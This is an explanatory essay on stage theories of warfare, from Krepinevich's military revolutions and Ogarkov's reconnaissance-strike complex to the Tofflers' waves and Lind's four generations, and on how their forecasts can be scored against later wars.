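# How well stage theories of warfare have predicted technological change

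## What a stage theory of warfare claims

A stage theory of warfare divides the history of war into successive forms, each with its own weapons, tactics and organization, and its proponents use the sequence to predict the next form. Soldiers, historians, futurists and governments have all built such theories, which multiplied around the end of the Cold War. The Soviet threat that had shaped Western armies disappeared, and in the 1991 Gulf War an American-led coalition defeated Iraq's army in a hundred hours of ground fighting, leading many officers to wonder whether a new age of war had begun. China's armed forces now plan around their own sequence, whose last stage centers on AI.

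Armies want such theories because whoever approves a weapons program has to guess what war will look like a generation later. A major American program commonly takes about two decades from concept to first use, and the science beneath it can take another ten years or more (Kott and Perconti, *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, 2018).

### Sorting the past and forecasting the future

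A scheme of stages can do two jobs. One is to sort events that have already happened, as when a teacher tells cadets that massed manpower gave way to firepower, and firepower to maneuver. Such a scheme is good if it helps the cadets see what those events had in common, and it matters little if another teacher divides them differently. Published schemes do vary. The defense analyst Andrew Krepinevich, in *Cavalry to Computer* (The National Interest, 1994), counted as many as ten military revolutions since the fourteenth century. The historians Knox and Murray, in *The Dynamics of Military Revolution, 1300-2050* (2001), counted five since about 1618. The US Army officer John Morris, in *On the Precipice of a New Era of Warfare* (Modern War Institute), grouped those five into two "paradigms" and asked whether a third was near.

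The dividing lines between stages matter much more in forecasting. The clearest case is *The Changing Face of War* (1989), in which the civilian writer William Lind and four American officers divided modern war into three generations and dated the third from the German offensive of spring 1918. Since that generation was then more than 70 years old, they asked whether it was not "about time for a fourth generation to appear". But the German army added tanks to the ideas behind that offensive only later, and other proponents of the theory date the third generation from the Second World War. On that dating it was about 50 years old in 1989, and the fourth looks less overdue.

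Two other schemes have been widely influential. The futurists Alvin and Heidi Toffler linked how societies fight to how they produce wealth, as the military analyst Nofi (2006) explains in *Recent Trends in Thinking about Warfare*. Chinese officers describe a shift from mechanized to informatized war (war built on information networks) and then to "intelligentized" war, which Colonel Liu Xiaoguang attributes to AI and related technologies.

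| Scheme | Stages | What drives the change | What comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krepinevich's ten revolutions | Infantry, artillery, sail and shot, fortress, gunpowder, Napoleonic, land warfare, naval, interwar, nuclear | New technology, once new weapons systems, ways of operating and organization join it | Finding and precisely hitting far more targets, over a wider area, in far less time |
| The Tofflers' three waves | Agricultural, industrial, information | How a society produces its wealth | Small forces of specialists with very precise weapons |
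| The four generations | Massed manpower, firepower, maneuver, and a fourth | Technology and ideas, in shares that vary | Dispersed conflict that targets the enemy's society and political will |
| China's three stages | Mechanized, informatized, intelligentized | The leading technology of each period | War with AI at its center |

The proponents derived the forecasts in the last column in different ways. Lind and colleagues counted the years between generations and extended trends. Each generation had scattered soldiers more widely, so the fourth would probably spread the battlefield across the enemy's whole society. The Tofflers inferred changes in armies from changes in the economy. Krepinevich compared the Gulf War to Cambrai in November 1917, where British tanks and aircraft broke the German line within hours but British commanders had made no plans to exploit the gap. If the comparison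 held, the early 1990s were roughly equivalent to the early 1920s, with the real change still to come. All of these inferences rest on very few cases. Lind and colleagues' three generations include only two transitions, which is weak evidence for forecasting when the next one is due.

The schemes are also less settled than a table suggests. Nofi notes that proponents of fourth-generation warfare disagree about what it is. Thomas Hammes, a retired Marine colonel, ends the first generation with the Napoleonic Wars, while Lind's later writing extends it to the early twentieth century.

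### Military revolutions and revolutions in military affairs

Krepinevich called his ten episodes "military revolutions", a phrase historians already used for a broader change in both armies and states. Michael Roberts introduced it in the 1950s to describe northern Europe between 1560 and 1660. On his account, Dutch and Swedish commanders reorganized their infantry to use firearms more effectively. The new tactics needed trained men, so rulers began to keep permanent armies, and the effort to pay for them helped create the modern state.

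Knox and Murray separated the two meanings. A military revolution grows out of vast social and political change, and it remakes states and societies along with armies. A revolution in military affairs (RMA) is a narrower cluster of changes in technology, tactics, doctrine (the official principles by which a force plans to fight) or organization, which military institutions direct, though usually with difficulty. The French Revolution was a military revolution because mass conscription in 1793 changed what a government could demand of its citizens, which allowed armies to grow. Germany's victory over France in 1940 is an example of an RMA. According to Krepinevich, the British and French had armored forces about equal to Germany's in size and quality, and the Germans won because they had worked out how to use theirs.

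Most of Krepinevich's ten military revolutions are better called revolutions in military affairs (RMAs). His definition requires new technology, new ways of operating and new organization to combine and fundamentally change the character of conflict, often increasing fighting power tenfold or more. Two of the ten, the Napoleonic and the nuclear, also correspond to military revolutions on Knox and Murray's list.

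The difference matters for forecasting because a general staff can set out to produce an RMA, but no army controls the forces behind a military revolution. Murray adds in *Thoughts on RMAs and the Rise of the West* that few participants in either had any sense of the larger picture. He counted four military revolutions in 1997, and the 2001 list added a fifth, nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles. By 2021 the fifth had become a broader upheaval in science, information technology and communications, which began toward the end of the Second World War and whose outcome he thought difficult to predict. Forecasters must extrapolate from this latest stage, which is the one historians have had most trouble naming.

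### Order, break, arrival and advantage

Someone who uses a stage theory to plan for the future usually relies on four claims at once:

- **Order:** the history of war falls into a sequence of stages.
- **Break:** the change from one stage to the next is abrupt.
- **Arrival:** a particular next stage is now on its way.
- **Advantage:** whoever enters that stage first gains a decisive edge.

Lind and colleagues made all four claims within a few paragraphs. They granted that military development is mostly continuous, but argued that the modern era had seen three "watersheds" and warned that a country slow to adapt to the next one risked "catastrophic defeat".

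Others hold the claims in weaker forms. Chinese planners rank the three stages but don't insist that an army finish one before it begins the next. When the leadership added intelligentization to its guidelines in 2020, it declared only mechanization "basically accomplished", according to Pekingnology's *Once-in-a-generation change in PLA guidelines*. To illustrate an abrupt break, Krepinevich compared a military revolution to water that turns to ice at a fixed temperature, but he allowed that the naval shift from wood and sail to steel and turbines took about half a century. He argued that people recognize abruptly that the old methods no longer work, however long the underlying change takes. This preserves the claim of an abrupt break but makes it harder to test, because a recognition is much harder to date than the launch of a ship.

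Krepinevich was most careful in his claims about military advantage. He thought early leads had become short: Britain launched the battleship *Dreadnought* in 1906, and by 1910 Germany had partly offset the gain. But he added that a short lead can still decide a war, as France learned in 1940. The Strategy Bridge's *China's Quest for an AI Revolution in Warfare* attributes a blunter warning to the Chinese officer Liu Guozhi: "Whoever doesn't disrupt will be disrupted!"

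Some of the four claims can hold while others fail, as Krepinevich's own forecast shows. In 1994 he expected great gains in the ability to find targets and hit them precisely. Nine years later, in *The Unfinished Revolution in Military Affairs* (Issues in Science and Technology), he reported that precision-guided weapons had risen from 7 percent of the bombs dropped on Iraq in 1991 to about 70 percent in the 2003 invasion. But he did not think warfare had yet broken with the past. He argued that Iraq's army had fought in a manner the Germans of 1940 would have recognized, and that the combination of a few ground soldiers and American air power that stood out in Afghanistan had already stopped a North Vietnamese offensive in 1972. He conceded that there was a strong case for calling precision weapons a transformation in themselves. The bomb figures cannot settle that disagreement, because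 it depends on what counts as a new kind of war, and nobody had defined that in advance.

### What makes a forecast scorable

A forecast can be tested only if it states which technology will appear, by when, how it will affect fighting, and who will benefit. The technology and date specify the claim of arrival, the effect on fighting specifies the claim of a break, and the beneficiary specifies the claim of advantage. "By 2040, cheap drones will destroy most of the tanks lost in wars between states, and the side with more drones will usually win" may be a poor forecast, but people could check it in 2040 if they agreed on a definition of "cheap". Creators Syndicate's *China Prepares for 'Informationized' War* quotes China's 2019 defense white paper as placing intelligent warfare "on the horizon", which no future event could prove wrong because the phrase gives no date.

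Kott and Perconti ran into this problem when they scored forecasts that American authors made in the 1990s about the year 2020. They considered Krepinevich's 1992 assessment of the coming revolution insightful and prescient, but left it out because it gave no date. They also discarded vague statements such as "growing role of information". A remaining forecast counted as entirely true if by 2020 any technologically developed country had built the system and proved it in tests, put it on sale, or used it even experimentally. They chose this standard because, they argued, the effect of a weapon often cannot be seen until a sizable war breaks out. The standard is reasonable for research managers, but it covers only the first two items, so a high score is not evidence that warfare changed or that anyone gained from being early.

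Vagueness is common in long-range forecasts on any subject. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Luke Muehlhauser's 2019 review for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, gives two contrasting examples. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 can be checked by measurement, but checking a 1964 forecast of "reliable" weather prediction between 1972 and 1988 requires someone to decide what "reliable" means. Muehlhauser also asks for a stated probability, since a forecaster who is right half the time has done well if he claimed 50 percent confidence and badly if he claimed 90. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, uses a stricter test, that a clairvoyant should be able to answer the question without asking what it means. One of its questions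 was whether a given country would, within 25 years, officially declare that it had nuclear weapons and back the declaration with a verifiable test explosion, though even that wording left some cases open to dispute.

Even a precise forecast may be too easy, so judging it requires a baseline, which is the score that a simple rule would have earned on the same questions. The rule may be to guess at random, extend a trend or predict little change. Tetlock and colleagues chose outcomes that changed in 5 to 25 percent of cases over 25 years. Always answering "no change" would therefore have been right 75 to 95 percent of the time, and an expert who scored 80 percent might have done no better than that rule. Forecasts of military technology can be too easy in the same way. Kott and Perconti scored a forecast that tanks would fire laser-guided munitions, but American aircraft had dropped some nine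 thousand laser-guided bombs on Southeast Asia in 1972, so someone could have made the forecast just by extending that trend.

The claim that a new stage is arriving also needs a baseline, and Krepinevich's count of ten revolutions in about seven centuries gives a crude one of one revolution every 70 years. If each year carries the same independent chance *f* of a revolution beginning, the chance that at least one begins within *T* years is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*. With *f* at one in 70, the chance over 15 years is about 19 percent. Counting only the five revolutions in the two centuries before he wrote raises it to about 32 percent. Both estimates are only as reliable as his list, but they can be used to judge whether analysts who announce a revolution do better than the base rate.

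Scoring old forecasts also misses false negatives, which are developments that happened without being predicted. It can only reveal false positives, which are predicted developments that did not happen. Early in the Second World War, senior British airmen thought a long-range escort fighter was technically infeasible, but by March 1944 American Mustangs were escorting bombers to Berlin. Kott and Perconti consider false negatives just as serious as false positives, because a country that does not foresee an important weapon may first meet it in an enemy's hands. They did not try to measure false negatives, and called this perhaps the most profound limitation of their study. Measuring them would require starting with the weapons and methods that mattered in later wars and looking for each one in earlier forecasts.

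## The case that war changes by revolutions

The American theory of revolutions in military affairs grew out of Soviet military writing. Soviet theorists counted two revolutions in early and mid-twentieth-century war, as Watts explains in *The Maturing Revolution in Military Affairs* (2011). Engines, aircraft and chemical weapons started one during the First World War, and atomic weapons and ballistic missiles started another at the end of the Second. From the mid-1970s, Soviet theorists wrote about a third, a "military-technical revolution" in which sensors and computers would guide non-nuclear weapons to distant targets.

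Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, who headed the Soviet General Staff from 1977 to 1984, became the best-known advocate of the idea that war changes by revolutions. *Marshal Ogarkov on Modern War* (FitzGerald, 1986) shows from his articles and books that his reasoning began with nuclear weapons. Both superpowers had so many that neither could destroy the other's in a single attack, and he wrote in 1983 that "only suicides can gamble on a nuclear first strike". Any usable advantage would therefore have to come from conventional weapons. In 1984 he predicted that new ones would raise conventional destructive power "by at least an order of magnitude". He also thought the main weapons systems now changed every 10 to 12 years, and he warned officers against "unthinking attachment to the old ways".

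Soviet theorists called the central system a reconnaissance-strike complex. An airborne radar finds a column of tanks far behind the front, a computer network passes the position to a missile battery, and the missile scatters small munitions that home in on the vehicles. The system must work quickly because the column keeps moving. An army that could do this reliably could strike forces behind the front line without first fighting through it.

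The United States was already developing such a system. In 1978 the Pentagon's research agency DARPA combined several projects under the name Assault Breaker to stop the second wave of a Soviet attack on Western Europe before it reached the front. William Perry, then the Pentagon's head of research, said that year that precision weapons could revolutionize warfare. But most of his colleagues saw them as a way to offset the Soviet advantage in numbers, according to *The Impact of Cultural Factors on the US Revolution in Military Affairs*. Starting in 1974, the CIA translated Soviet books on the subject. It described the reconnaissance-strike complex accurately but concluded that the new technology would bring only gradual improvements.

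Andrew Marshall, who directed the Office of Net Assessment, a small Pentagon staff that compares American military strength with that of rivals, disagreed. By 1987 he had decided that the Soviet theorists were right. In January 1991, while American aircraft were bombing Iraq, he and Krepinevich, then an army officer on his staff, discussed how they would recognize a new "blitzkrieg". Krepinevich's assessment circulated in July 1992 and appeared in print as *The Military-Technical Revolution* (2002). In 1993 Marshall began to write "revolution in military affairs" instead, because readers of the older phrase tended to think only of technology, which he expected to be the least important part.

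Marshall's foreword to the published version gives two reasons for caution about this history. First, his office had noticed how much the American programs worried Soviet officers, and it favored more investment partly to "intensify those concerns". The Soviet theory was therefore useful to the Pentagon whether or not it was true. Second, the conclusion that a revolution had begun came from panels of invited experts, who reached what Marshall called "a consensus". Their agreement is some evidence, but none of them had yet seen two armies fight with these weapons.

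### Four elements and the aircraft carrier

Krepinevich divided a military revolution into four elements: technological change, the military systems that use it, operational innovation and organizational adaptation. He wrote in The National Interest that each is necessary but none is sufficient. That is why the French army of 1940 was ready "to wage World War I more effectively", as Krepinevich put it in 1992, even though its tanks matched Germany's.

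Naval aviation between the world wars shows how the elements combine. Early naval aircraft were fragile and carried little, but during the 1920s and 1930s better engines and airframes let them carry heavier bombs and torpedoes much farther. The aircraft carriers they flew from came partly through diplomacy. The Washington naval treaty of 1922 stopped new battleship construction, and the United States and Japan converted unfinished large warships into carriers. In *Military Transformation as a Competitive Systemic Process*, a study that Marshall sponsored, O'Neil (2003) finds that the ban pushed both navies to look for striking power in aircraft and submarines.

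Admirals still had to decide what carriers were for. Officers in both navies generally thought battleships decided wars at sea, and both expected one great battle in the western Pacific. Aircraft could scout, report where shells were landing and weaken the enemy before that battle, which made a battleship fleet somewhat better at what it already did. The radical alternative was to send aircraft in large numbers to sink the enemy's main ships from far beyond the range of their guns. A battleship's heaviest guns could reach about 20 miles, and carrier aircraft could strike at roughly ten times that distance. In the Coral Sea in May 1942, the opposing fleets fought a battle in which their ships never sighted each other.

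The two navies organized this capability differently. In April 1941 Japan grouped its large carriers into a single striking force, the First Air Fleet, and six of them attacked Pearl Harbor together that December. The US Navy usually built a task force around one carrier until 1943, when groups of several became standard. O'Neil describes the broader difference as one of style. In his account, the Japanese navy had a precise idea of how it would fight and worked intensely to perfect it, which helped it in carrier operations. The Americans were less focused and gave more freedom to specialists whose ideas fitted no existing plan. O'Neil argues that Japan had the technical ability to develop radar as early as the United States did, but that radar didn't fit its navy's plan. At Midway in June 1942, only the American carriers had radar.

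Both navies also tested their ideas in war games and exercises. According to O'Neil, they used these mostly to refine what they already believed, and so met more painful surprises in war.

Britain began with a lead in naval aviation and lost it. Military Strategy Magazine's *War on the Waves* notes that the British, American and Japanese navies faced similar technological opportunities but used them differently. Van Tol (1997), in *Military Innovation and Carrier Aviation*, judges that the revolution succeeded in the US Navy but less so in the Royal Navy. One cause was that the Royal Air Force controlled the navy's aircraft for most of the period. Krepinevich argues in The National Interest that Britain fell behind because it had to prepare for war in Europe, small colonial wars and war with Japan, while the Americans and the Japanese could each plan for one opponent in one ocean.

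The carrier case strongly supports the claim that a force must reorganize around new technology to benefit from it, but gives less support to the claim that an early start brings a decisive advantage. Krepinevich himself observed that neither the Americans nor the Japanese achieved the kind of dominance that Germany enjoyed on land from 1939 to 1942, because both had seen what carriers could do. O'Neil adds that the United States gained the advantage in the Pacific before its industrial output made much difference, and he credits its skill at planning and supplying operations over great distances. That skill appears on no list of military revolutions, and American officers had learned much of it in France in 1917 and 1918.

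### Why rivals must respond early

The practical force of the theory lies in its advice to act before the evidence is complete. Krepinevich's argument, assembled from the 1992 assessment and the 1994 article, runs as follows:

1. At intervals, the four elements combine to multiply fighting power.
2. The major powers usually get the technology at about the same time, so the gain goes to whoever works out how to use it. Japan built a first-rate carrier force with an economy about a seventh the size of America's.
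3. The gain devalues older kinds of strength, so the leading power has the most to lose.
4. Rivals copy or offset a lead within a few years, but a war may break out during those years.
5. Armies often adapt too slowly even after a warning. France had eight months between Germany's campaign in Poland and its own invasion, and it did not change its methods enough.
6. A new revolution has begun.
7. A major power should therefore start to adapt before a war proves that it must.

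Someone could accept all the history and still doubt that a new revolution had begun in the early 1990s. The case for adapting early can still hold despite some of that doubt, because it resembles the case for buying insurance. Let *p* be the chance that a revolution is coming, *L* the loss that early adaptation would prevent, and *C* the cost of adapting early. Adapting early is worthwhile if *p* × *L* is greater than *C*. At the crude base rate of 19 percent over 15 years, it is worthwhile if *C* is less than 19 percent of *L*, and *L* might be the loss from defeat by another great power.

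An army that adapts early can still choose the wrong direction, which makes the calculation less favorable. If it has only an even chance of picking the right concept, the value of acting early falls by half. The argument is therefore much stronger for cheap experiments than for large purchases, and its proponents mostly drew that conclusion. Marshall wanted the Pentagon to buy small numbers of new weapons for experimental units and to protect innovative officers' careers. Krepinevich asked whether the United States should scrap its existing weapons and answered "Probably not". He pointed out that Germany hadn't needed to make every division a tank division, and that a force built entirely around the latest technology might soon need replacing.

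Krepinevich expected rapid obsolescence because he thought the intervals between revolutions were shrinking and that the world might be entering an era of "continuous, overlapping" revolution. If revolutions overlap, it is hard to say where one stage ends and another begins, or which one an army should prepare for.

### The Gulf War as proof

The 1991 Gulf War gave the theory a public example. Perry wrote afterwards that new sensors, precision guidance and systems for suppressing enemy defenses had given American forces "a revolutionary advance in military capability" (quoted in Collins and Futter, *Reflecting on the Revolution in Military Affairs*, 2016). Coalition casualties were less than 0.5% of the official projections. In 1993 the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, estimated that guided weapons were 12 to 20 times more effective than unguided ones for each target destroyed.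 Ogarkov had predicted a gain of that order of magnitude nine years earlier, but the board's estimate was for bombs dropped on a weak opponent, not for the fighting power of a whole force.

Krepinevich and Marshall more cautiously saw the war as an early trial, like the British tank attack at Cambrai. Krepinevich noted that the United States took nearly six months to connect its systems, struggled to find Iraq's mobile missiles and often could not tell what its bombs had destroyed. Iraq also neglected simple countermeasures. These points support his view that much more change was to come, but they also make the war weaker evidence for any theory, since a competent enemy might have reduced the gains considerably.

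Cebrowski and Garstka's *Network Centric Warfare* (1998), an article in the US Naval Institute's *Proceedings*, gave the theory a new emphasis. Arthur Cebrowski, a vice admiral who took charge of the Naval War College later that year, wanted the navy to focus less on individual ships and aircraft and more on the network that connects them. He described how this would work in *An Emerging Military Response to the Information Age*. Units would share what their sensors detect, so that commanders at every level saw the same picture. Commanders could then act on information faster, and scattered units could coordinate without waiting for detailed orders.

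When a ship's radar detects an incoming aircraft that the ship can't hit, another ship may be able to fire. In a fleet organized around individual ships, the first ship reports the contact to a headquarters, which orders the second to fire. In a networked fleet, the second ship already has the same radar track and can fire at once. Larger fleets also gain more from sharing, because *n* ships form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs that can exchange data. Ten ships have 45 pairs, and 20 ships have 190. Cebrowski concluded that forces would become "vastly more decentralized", as he told Route Fifty for *Cebrowski makes call for bottom-up IT* (1998).

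Cebrowski reached this view more by deduction than by comparing past wars. Armed Forces Journal's *Disruptive voice* describes him as reasoning that society was moving from the industrial to the information age, and that this shift would change the sources of military power because earlier shifts of that size had done so. The Tofflers had argued much the same. Cebrowski and Garstka also borrowed from business, where a firm with an early lead can sometimes shut its competitors out, as VHS videotape shut out Betamax. They expected the side with the better network in a war to act so quickly that its enemy would run out of useful options.

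Thomas Hammes, the Marine colonel who later wrote on fourth-generation warfare, objected to this business analogy. In *War Isn't A Rational Business*, he summarizes the two men's claim as total dominance on the battlefield, with an enemy so overmatched that it must submit. The business cases do leave out the danger of attack. A retailer seldom has to worry that competitors will jam its computers or destroy its warehouses, but a military's enemy will try to do both. Network-centric warfare nevertheless had great influence in the Pentagon. The US Army's Future Combat Systems, a planned family of light vehicles that would rely on information more than heavy armor, rested on the same reasoning.

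### What proponents predicted

Proponents differed in emphasis, but together they made four predictions specific enough to compare with later wars.

| Prediction | What proponents expected | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller forces | A small, highly trained force with advanced weapons does the work of a large one | Whether states with such forces win major wars with fewer troops |
| Precision replaces mass | Long-range guided strikes become the main way of fighting, and tanks, crewed aircraft and large warships become less central | Whether armies still need great quantities of shells, vehicles and soldiers |
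| Less uncertainty in battle | Sensors and networks show one side most of the battlefield and hide it from the other | How often the side with better sensors is surprised |
| Rivals acquire the same weapons | Other states use missiles and sensors to keep American ships and aircraft at a distance | Whether they field such weapons and whether American forces stay farther away |

In 1995, Kievit and Metz of the US Army's Strategic Studies Institute wrote that the Gulf War had suggested to a small band of analysts of the revolution in military affairs that a "small but very advanced" American military could protect the country's interests with unprecedented efficiency.

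Marshall and Krepinevich made the prediction about precision. Marshall suggested in 1993 that long-range precision strike could become "the dominant operational approach". Krepinevich listed the weapons he expected to decline but did not dismiss any of them. He expected tanks, for example, to move into a supporting role but still be needed, because armies would have to take and hold ground and would sometimes lack room to fight at long range.

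According to Collins and Futter, Admiral William Owens's "system of systems", which would join sensors, communications and weapons, led enthusiasts to believe that technology could remove the "fog of war", a commander's uncertainty in battle. Krepinevich instead expected a continuing contest between "hiders" and "finders". Finders would gain from better sensors, and hiders would respond with decoys, tunnels, jamming and constant movement. Some hiders would fight as close as possible to the stronger army so that it could not safely use its long-range weapons. Krepinevich also expected some states to see nuclear weapons as an effective countermeasure.

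Few of these predictions had firm dates. In 1992 Krepinevich thought the change could take another one or two decades, and in The National Interest in 1994 he allowed for either ten or fifteen years or several decades. So even if a critic said in 2010 that the faster version had failed, a defender could still wait for the slower one.

The predictions also conflict. A small force with a clear view of the battlefield depends on a technological lead, and Krepinevich expected such leads to be short. Once an opponent also has guided missiles and good sensors, both sides must hide and lose equipment faster, and the side with larger reserves may regain its advantage. A war between equals could therefore confirm the prediction that rivals acquire the same weapons and refute the prediction that small forces can win.

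### How far the revolution had come by 2011

Marshall measured progress by comparing the present with the years between the world wars. In 1993 he placed the American military "perhaps in 1922", meaning that it could not yet foresee how war would change. When asked again in 2008, after the invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq, he said it was "not at 1930".

Many of his colleagues thought this absurd. Watts reports that at a workshop in March 2009 they pointed to the rise of guided weapons, and one of them placed the American military in the equivalent of the early 1960s. Munitions figures support their view. American-led forces used more than 230,000 munitions in the 1991 air campaign against Iraq and fewer than 28,000 in 2003. Roughly 18,000 were guided in each campaign, so almost all of the decrease was in unguided bombs. The comparison is loose because the two campaigns had different aims,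 but it is good evidence that precision had replaced mass in American air attack.

Marshall answered that his colleagues had chosen the wrong measure. Neither the Taliban nor Iraq's army had precision weapons of its own, so the United States had made its traditional methods more efficient without needing to invent new ones. In Watts's account, nobody could know what a mature revolution would look like until American forces had adapted to an enemy with large numbers of guided weapons and the means to aim them. This condition follows from the theory, which defines a revolution by new ways of fighting. But it also meant that most of the available evidence could not count against the theory, since no American war after 1991 had been against such an enemy.

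Watts thought that period was ending. China had built radars that could find American carriers far out at sea and was testing a ballistic missile to hit them. In Millennium Challenge, a large American war game in 2002, a retired Marine general sank 16 American ships in a surprise attack. He commanded the forces that planners expected Iran to have by 2007. Watts also expected guided weapons to reach armed groups. Hezbollah had fired about 4,000 rockets at Israel in 2006, nearly all unguided. With modern guidance, it could have aimed at particular buildings instead of whole cities.

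From this he drew five possible changes by 2050:

- American dependence on satellites and computer networks could become a serious weakness.
- Aircraft carriers and other surface warships might not survive within range of an enemy's missiles.
- Better sensors and air defenses could erode the advantages of stealth aircraft.
- Massed ground forces, ports and bases would become highly vulnerable.
- Sending conventional forces overseas in the traditional way could become too difficult and costly.

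Marshall's comparison also implies a rough date for the equivalent of 1939. If the American military was at the equivalent of 1922 in 1993 and about 1929 in 2008, it covered seven years of the earlier period in fifteen. At that pace it would reach 1939 in about 2029. Marshall never offered the comparison as a timetable, but that date is close to the period he had asked analysts to concentrate on, 2030 to 2040.

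## The case for generations and waves of warfare

Krepinevich and Marshall started from weapons and asked what else had to change before the weapons made much difference. The Tofflers started from the economy. In 1989, Lind and four co-authors attributed some past changes in warfare to technology and others to ideas. Both the Tofflers and Lind's group found readers in the American military during the 1990s, but the Tofflers saw the Gulf War as the first war of a new age, while Lind came to see it as a throwback.

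### The Tofflers' waves

Alvin Toffler told *Wired* magazine in 1993 that "the way you make war is the way you make wealth." He and his wife, Heidi, published *War and Anti-War* that year, but they had already made their case in newspaper articles in March 1991, days after the Gulf War ended. They argued that an economy determines how many people can leave work to fight, which weapons they carry and what habits of organization they bring to an army.

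*A New Theory of Warfare* (Los Angeles Times, 1991) explained that more than 90 percent of people in farming societies had to work the land, so a European lord on the offensive could keep his men in the field for only 40 days a year. Craftsmen made weapons as they made farm tools, by hand and to no common standard, and soldiers mostly killed each other at close range.

With industrialization, factories turned out standard weapons for mass armies, and the armies copied the factory's division of labor, with specialized branches, general staffs and written orders. The Tofflers' Los Angeles Times series presents mass destruction as the military counterpart of mass production. One of their examples is the American raid on Tokyo in March 1945, in which 334 bombers destroyed 16 square miles of the city and killed 84,000 civilians.

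If information replaces mass production as the main source of wealth, armies should change again. In *'Thinking System' Replaces the Destructive Mindless Warrior* (Los Angeles Times, 1991), the Tofflers compared two American tanks. In Vietnam, an M-60 crew had to stop before firing and had almost no chance of hitting a target 2,000 yards away at night. In 1991, an M-1 crew could fire on the move and hit nine times out of ten. An army that misses less often needs to ship fewer shells, much as a firm with good data can hold less stock.

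The book went further. The Publishers Weekly review *War and Anti-War* mentions battlefield robots and pilotless combat aircraft, and The Independent's *Smart armour takes on softskin troops* adds ant-sized robots that would swarm into guarded buildings. Pilotless combat aircraft are now common, unlike ant-sized robots.

Critics first attacked the Tofflers' history. The Tofflers paired mass production with the mass conscription of the French Revolution, and pointed out that France made 7,000 cannons in 1793. DiNardo and Hughes (1995) replied in *Some Cautionary Thoughts on Information Warfare* that Napoleon's armies were not a product of mass production, and that nation-states were recognizable well before industry spread across Europe. This objection is serious, because an economy cannot have caused a kind of army that came before it. Knox and Murray's political explanation for 1793 fits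 the dates better. Bunker (1995), in *The Tofflerian Paradox*, also judged that the agricultural and industrial categories distorted the history of Western warfare.

The US Army essentially adopted the theory in a 1994 planning document, *Force XXI*. *Force XXI* described Robert E. Lee's 1863 victory at Chancellorsville as a victory in an information war. DiNardo and Hughes answered that the Union commander, Joseph Hooker, knew as much about Lee's movements as Lee knew about his. Hooker saw the Confederates marching but mistook the march for a retreat.

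The forecasts have a mixed record. The Tofflers wrote that information-age nations, unlike farming societies, have no need to seize territory. Overton (2023), reviewing the book thirty years later, contrasted this claim with Russia's invasion of Ukraine. A defender could reply that Russia, which relies largely on oil and gas, isn't yet an information-age economy. The Taliban's victory in Afghanistan is harder to explain. The Tofflers held that industrial societies had usually defeated farming ones for two centuries, yet the Taliban, fighting in one of the world's poorest and most rural countries, outlasted the United States, the leading information economy, and retook Kabul in 2021.

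The theory can accommodate even this, because the Tofflers accepted that older ways of fighting survive beside newer ones and that every war has its own mixture, or "wave formation". That is sensible as history, but it makes almost any single war compatible with the theory. They were more specific about massed ground combat, which they expected to last as long as "poor and angry nations" had only imprecise weapons. Yet Russia had satellites and cruise missiles in 2022 and still fought with massed artillery.

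### Four generations and two guesses

Lind and colleagues sorted the past by tactics and then asked what had caused each change.

| Generation | Weapons | How armies fought | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massed manpower | Smoothbore muskets | In lines and columns, with rigid drill | Technology and social conditions together |
| Firepower | Rifled muskets, machine guns, barbed wire, artillery firing from out of sight | Artillery did most of the destruction and infantry occupied the ground | Technology |
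| Maneuver | Similar weapons, with tanks added later | Attackers slipped past strongpoints and made the defense collapse from behind | Ideas, because Germany could not win a contest of industrial output |

From these cases they picked out trends they expected to continue: orders that leave small units to work out the details, less dependence on central supply, more maneuver, and an effort to make the enemy collapse internally instead of destroying him. They sketched two versions of a fourth generation, one driven by technology and one by ideas, because each had been the main cause of a past change and the trends did not show which would cause the next.

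In the technology-driven version, robotics, remotely piloted vehicles, AI and communications that are hard to intercept could radically alter tactics. Units would combine scouting with striking. Remote "smart" machines with preprogrammed AI might play a key role, and the best defense might be to hide from them or deceive them. Weapons that fire concentrated energy instead of shells might let a very few soldiers do the work of a brigade, normally several thousand. The paper also predicted that dependence on such technology would create new weaknesses, such as exposure to computer viruses. It expressed doubt that the American system for buying weapons could turn any of this into equipment that worked in combat.

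The idea-driven version of the fourth generation started from terrorism. A terrorist bypasses the enemy's army, attacks civilians at home and uses a free society's openness against it. "The Changing Face of War: Into the Fourth Generation" compared a $500 million stealth bomber to a car with a bomb in its trunk, which looks like every other car. It then considered what would happen if such methods were combined with high technology, skillful use of television news and a base in a religion or ideology instead of a country. The article said that terrorism was not itself the fourth generation, that it had so far been "largely ineffective", and that the article's own answers might prove to be "false leads".

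### How the theory changed

Five years later, three of the original group chose between their guesses and developed the version driven by ideas. In *Fourth Generation Warfare*, Lind, Schmitt and Wilson (1994) dismissed the Gulf War as a replay of the Second World War in Europe "with updated weapons". They argued that high technology worked only against an enemy willing to fight the same way, and that in places such as Somalia the enemy had refused.

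Lind and his co-authors borrowed their central idea from the historian Martin van Creveld. In *The Transformation of War* (1991) he argued that wars in which a government directs, an army fights and a people supports them both are historically unusual. Writers call such wars "trinitarian", after the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz's threefold description of war. For most of history clans, cities, religious orders and trading companies also made war, and Lind and his co-authors expected wars of that kind to dominate again as states lost their citizens' loyalty. They applied this to the United States, where they thought multiculturalism was dissolving the common culture, the Marine Corps could split along lines of race and religion, and the next "real war" would probably take place on American soil. They also wrote that changes of generation are "seldom abrupt", which weakens their claim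 of a break between generations, and the idea of a generation depends on that break.

Hammes argued for a fourth generation on different grounds. He thought political, economic and social change drove every generation more than technology did, and he traced the fourth through a line of insurgents. Mao Zedong put political mobilization ahead of military strength. Ho Chi Minh aimed at the American public's willingness to continue the war. The Sandinistas in Nicaragua planned to win through political pressure because they did not expect a military victory. By 2004 Hammes was calling fourth-generation war an "evolved form of insurgency" that uses every available network to convince the enemy's leaders that their goals are unachievable or too costly. According to Nofi, a main selling point was Hammes's remark that this was the only kind of war America had ever lost, in Vietnam, Lebanon and Somalia.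 Nofi objected that Vietnam was at most one campaign in the Cold War, which America won.

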